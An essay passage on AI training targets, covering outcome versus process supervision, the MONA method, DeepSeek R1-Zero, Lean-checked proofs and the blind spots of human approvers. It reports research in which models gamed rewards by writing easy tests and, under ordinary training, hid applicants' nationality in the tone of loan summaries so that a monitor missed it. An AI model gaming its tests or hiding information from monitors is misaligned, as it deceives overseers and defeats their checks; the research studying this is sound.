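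Offensive language is a more mixed case. Offence is a reaction, so if a remark offends everyone, no laboratory test could show that it is inoffensive. But people can also react to a remark because they misunderstand what the writer meant. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when the instructions drew attention to the dialect. Without those instructions, the raters' reactions had partly reflected poor judgments about what the tweets meant.

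Averaging also needs care here. Suppose a phrase insults a group that makes up 5% of a website's users, and 90% of that group find it offensive, along with 10% of everyone else. Only 14% of all users object, so a majority vote would let the phrase through. A vote among doctors on a tumour removes individual errors, but the users who object here haven't made an error, and the vote discards the reactions that matter most.

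At an American four-way stop, drivers go in the order they arrived, and if two arrive together, a driver gives way to the car on the right. Who arrived first is a fact, but driving correctly also depends on what other drivers expect, because taking turns works only if everyone follows the same convention. *The New York Times* reported in 2015 that one of Google's test cars had got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009 because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept inching forward. A driverless car may need to copy the inching to show other drivers that it is about to go. It should expect people to roll through without stopping, but it has no reason to do so itself.

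A designer can separate the parts of a mixed task by asking what would make people take back their responses. If learning who wrote a tweet would change a rater's answer, that part of the answer was evidence, and the developer should supply that fact or measure it separately. The part people would stand by after learning all the relevant facts is a better candidate for the standard.

### Checking the steps when nobody can check the result

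Even when the answer is a plain fact, it may arrive too late to train on. Ought's *The spectrum* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, 2022) gives the examples of forecasting over decades and predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine. For such tasks it recommends supervising the process, which means judging whether each step is sensible. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

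Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a system trained on results will learn to game the measurement. They compare two ways to build a business adviser. A developer could train it on returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped supervisor. As a compromise, people could choose the acceptable options and let an opaque predictor pick among them.

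They admit that aiming for outcomes has usually worked better in machine learning than copying the human process. Networks trained end to end on a single score replaced early vision and language systems, whose parts people had designed and understood.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to choose the action that maximises

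reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second part:

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

Approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful an action will be. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being valid, but the program later earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds both rewards, so it favours easy tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when rewarding the choice of tests, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy ones. In the actual experiment, the MONA agent earned less of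 the measured reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned about the thin margin between income and spending for an English teacher with identical figures. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found nothing. The MONA agent didn't learn this code, and did about as well as an honest agent could.

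MONA can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues discuss "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably never learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. MONA also can't prevent an agent from misleading its overseer in a single step, as a sycophantic answer does.

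MONA also conflicts with one remedy for raters' mistakes, showing them the result before they judge. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision model did with each summary, the agent learned to influence that copy and the hidden code came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes more generally that the more approval depends on results, the closer the method gets to ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers who want raters to judge with hindsight therefore have to keep the assistant from influencing the results, which is harder when it acts in the world than it was in the shopping experiment.

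### Methods people can follow but wouldn't use

Ought's proposal and MONA both require steps that a person can evaluate. This is a weaker condition than the human-process target, because the model doesn't have to think like a person. For example, a program might compare a shadow on an X-ray with 10,000 earlier cases and display the closest 20 with their biopsy results. No radiologist would have the patience to do this, but a radiologist can follow the method and check the 20 cases.

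A process can also be human-like but impossible to check step by step. A radiologist, for example, may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to explain how, and a model that copied this process faithfully would have the same problem. A designer who wants oversight should therefore ask for a process that people can follow. Asking for one that people would use themselves requires a separate reason, such as coordinating with people in traffic.

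### Training on results alone

The company DeepSeek took the opposite approach with a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers withheld human examples of reasoning because they suspected that human patterns might stop the model from finding better ones. They took a model trained only to predict text, gave it questions with known answers, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

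For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the correct format, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely, whatever reasoning led to them. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

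R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, from the same starting point. This time the developers first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added reinforcement learning.

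| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

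The first and third columns give the fairest comparison, since both models had by then learned from results. The one that began with human-style examples was worse at mathematics and science and better at programming and following instructions. On AIME, the difference is about one question out of 30. The table therefore gives some support to the developers' suspicion in mathematics and none in programming. The two models also differed in other ways, including a reward for keeping to a single language, which made reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

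Human work also influenced R1-Zero. Its starting model was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, which is why some of its early attempts were right. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, began with random moves.

The approach also depends on a reliable way to recognise a right answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models trained against them for a long time tend to exploit their weaknesses. For tasks such as writing, which no simple rule can grade, it relied on human examples and learned rewards, and kept that part of the training short.

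### From human markers to mechanical ones

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had already compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which trained a language model on grade-school math problems. The model got 23.5% of the answers wrong when it was rewarded only for final answers, and 22.3% wrong when it imitated people's written solutions.

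The models differed in their reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained only on answers contained a mistaken step, compared with 3.8% of those from a model trained with human feedback on each step. These rates are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both raters must judge a step mistaken, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

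The two approaches can overlap. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps better than they matched the correctness of the final answers, which it was trained to predict. Using this model as the source of reward lowered the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to their problems, where the easiest way to predict success may be to notice mistakes.

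OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a clearer advantage for step-by-step feedback on harder problems. A reward model trained on people's judgements of each step was better at picking solutions with correct answers than one trained on final answers, and the gap widened when there were more solutions to choose from. OpenAI presented this as a way to train a model on reasoning that people endorse without reducing its performance.

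Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have since labelled 152,005 proof steps without any human marking. In *LeanPRM*, they had a language model write each step twice, once in English and once in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the Lean version failed and a second model judged that the fault lay in the mathematics and not the syntax, they labelled that step and all later ones "incorrect".

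They then trained a small model to mark English proofs, using either the Lean labels or OpenAI's 800,000 human labels. On 200 new proofs, the version trained on Lean labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, compared with 60.3% for the version trained on human labels. This test favours the Lean version because the answer key came from the same procedure as the Lean labels. The Lean version also scored nine or ten points higher on two outside tests of difficult proofs, but eight points lower on a third test. The human labels came from easier problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to who did the marking.

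The mechanical labels can also be wrong. When another AI model reviewed 60 steps labelled with the two most common types of mathematical error, it rated 26 of them as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these 26 steps were good but their Lean versions were badly written.

Process supervision therefore no longer requires human supervision, and a step can be rewarded even if it looks nothing like what a person would write. Step rewards can still mislead, however. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that rewarding steps preserves the best results only if the rewards rank actions in a way compatible with the results they lead to. If a grader prefers a tidy step that leads to a solution 60% of the time over an odd one that does so 80% of the time, training on the grader's scores makes the model worse at solving problems.

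Training a model on results can also teach it to find faulty steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this effect in mathematics and, more weakly, in tasks where an AI uses tools. In tool-use tasks, a failure may come from something the AI didn't do, which leaves no faulty step to find.

### A proof that people accepted before they understood it

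On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He released no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

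The code was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) gives the reasons to trust the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's public mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

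Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published their account of that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped the statement to fit the proof. The checkers also needed scrutiny. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found many bugs in Lean's own checker and others during 2026, as AI became good at finding them. He had just finished a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the community ran it on Alpöge's code.

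People therefore endorsed the result because they endorsed the procedure that checked it. They did not need to follow the argument, and at first nobody could. Two days after the release, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provided a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it still relied on 13 assumptions that it didn't prove. Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that its conclusion is true, and to understand it they need a process they can follow.

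The procedure worked because the claim was short enough for people to read, checking each step was mechanical, and nothing in the proof could persuade a checker to be lenient. Few other fields meet all three conditions. Software tests are mechanical but cover only some of the ways a program can be used. A biopsy is hard to influence, but only patients who are referred for one get it. Experiments can test a scientific claim if other laboratories can repeat them.

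When advice about a career or a law can't be checked as a whole, the best substitute may be to break it into claims and check the ones that can be checked. A computer can recalculate a budget, and a reader can look up a cited statute. Deciding which results are worth having still takes judgement, because a checker can't settle that.

### Approval now, with more information, or after reflection

People may endorse an answer when they first hear it, after they learn more facts, or after long reflection, and a system built for one kind of endorsement can fail the others. For example, a patient may like a reassuring answer tonight but reject it tomorrow on learning that the dose was wrong. After a month of thought, she may decide that she prefers blunt advice even when it frightens her.

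In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) has a similar aim. Relying on approval bases the agent's actions on the judgment of a real person, who can be asked. But even after long consideration, the overseer may lack a fact needed to judge an action correctly.

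Philosophers have tried to remove that limit. Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory of 1952 defines a right action as one that an imaginary observer would approve of. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine other people's experiences, and is impartial, calm and consistent. Ideal-adviser theories, such as Peter Railton's from 1986, apply the idea to one person's good. They define what is good for you as what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. The adviser's wishes for itself would be a bad guide, because someone who knows everything has no wish to look up information that you may need.

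David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives open to you, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, but someone who knows all the others can't know some lives that way. A person who remembers 50 other ways of living can't experience what it is like to live contentedly in a village and know nothing else. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but would then have to weigh all the returning memories at once, and the shock might distort the adviser's judgement. Sobel also suggested that such a perfect being might see an ordinary human life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and give terrible advice.

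Real people can use John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which he set out most fully in 1971. They start from judgements they make calmly and confidently, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever seems weaker when the two conflict. For example, someone who believes moderators should follow the majority might consider the phrase that insults 5% of users, decide it should be removed, and amend the principle. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that this may only rearrange people's prejudices. If everyone starts with the same blind spot, they can arrive at principles that fit it perfectly.

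Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. He imagines someone who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, they want box B. An AI would similarly work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes converge. Yudkowsky saw that the extrapolated wishes might be so different from present ones that people today would not recognise them.

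The main difficulty with every version is that the more a developer idealises the judge, the harder it is to check whether the AI has predicted the judgement correctly, even though that judgement contains fewer present mistakes. If an AI predicts that we would approve if we were wiser, it may be right, or it may have made an error that its training favours.

More information doesn't settle whose approval counts, either. Suppose three equally large groups, all fully informed, rank three moderation rules:

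| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Even when nobody has made a mistake, there may be no rule that a majority endorses over every alternative. For example, two thirds of people might prefer rule A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Someone has to decide how to combine the rankings and who gets a vote, and people can disagree about that too.

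### How a blind spot returns at approval

A hospital might train a model with biopsy results as labels, without trying to copy radiologists, and still end up with one that shares their blind spot. Someone has to approve the model before the hospital uses it.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 90 nodules are ordinary and ten are behind the collarbone. Two models each find 80 of the ordinary nodules and raise 20 false alarms. The second also finds eight of the ten behind the collarbone. A panel of radiologists reviews everything the models flagged, can't see those eight, and counts them as mistakes.

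| Model | Nodules really found | Flags the panel accepts | Flags that are really correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the blind spot | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Finds most of the blind spot | 88% | 74% | 81% |

The panel will prefer the first model. If the developers keep adjusting the second until the panel is satisfied, they will train the blind spot back in, even without using human labels.

Reflection doesn't help, because the panel can study the same X-rays for a week and still see nothing. More information would help, but the panel has to know it needs it. The hospital could order CT scans for the 28 patients whose flags the panel rejects, and the scans would show that eight of the flags were right. They would still miss the two nodules that neither the model nor the panel found. To find those, the hospital would have to scan patients whom nobody suspects. If one patient in 100 has a nodule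 in the blind spot, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Computer-checked proofs have the same weak point, because even a perfect checker can't stop people from misreading what was proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

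An expert would catch that example in seconds, but other statements are much harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond the standard library. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

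Using other AI models to approve outcomes instead of people may only replace one blind spot with another. On the 200 proofs in the LeanPRM test, four leading commercial models all mislabelled the same 26. Some of the test's own labels for those proofs may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement.

Developers can't take people out of endorsement altogether, but they can turn the question into one that people answer well. With the CT scan, a person still has to read the image, but the nodule is no longer hidden behind a bone. Likewise, mathematicians judged a short statement and a few checking programs instead of 17 million lines. Developers can also test the approvers by mixing in cases from the suspected blind spot that have known answers and counting how many the approvers get wrong.

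### Choosing a target

| Situation | What to aim for | What people should judge |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement can settle the answer, as with a tumour | Measured outcomes | Whether the measurement captures what matters, and whom it leaves out |
| The human response is the standard, as with a photograph compressed for viewing | A match with the responses of the people concerned | The thing itself, in the conditions of real use |
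| Facts and responses both matter, as with offensive language or a four-way stop | Measured facts, plus the responses or conventions of those affected | Only the part that facts leave open |
| A trustworthy checker exists, as with a formal proof | Results that pass the checker | The exact claim, and the checker |
| Results come too late, but people can assess the steps | A process people can follow, even if they wouldn't use it | Each step, before its results are known |
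| People can reliably assess neither results nor steps | Limited use and weak optimisation | Whether to use the system at all |
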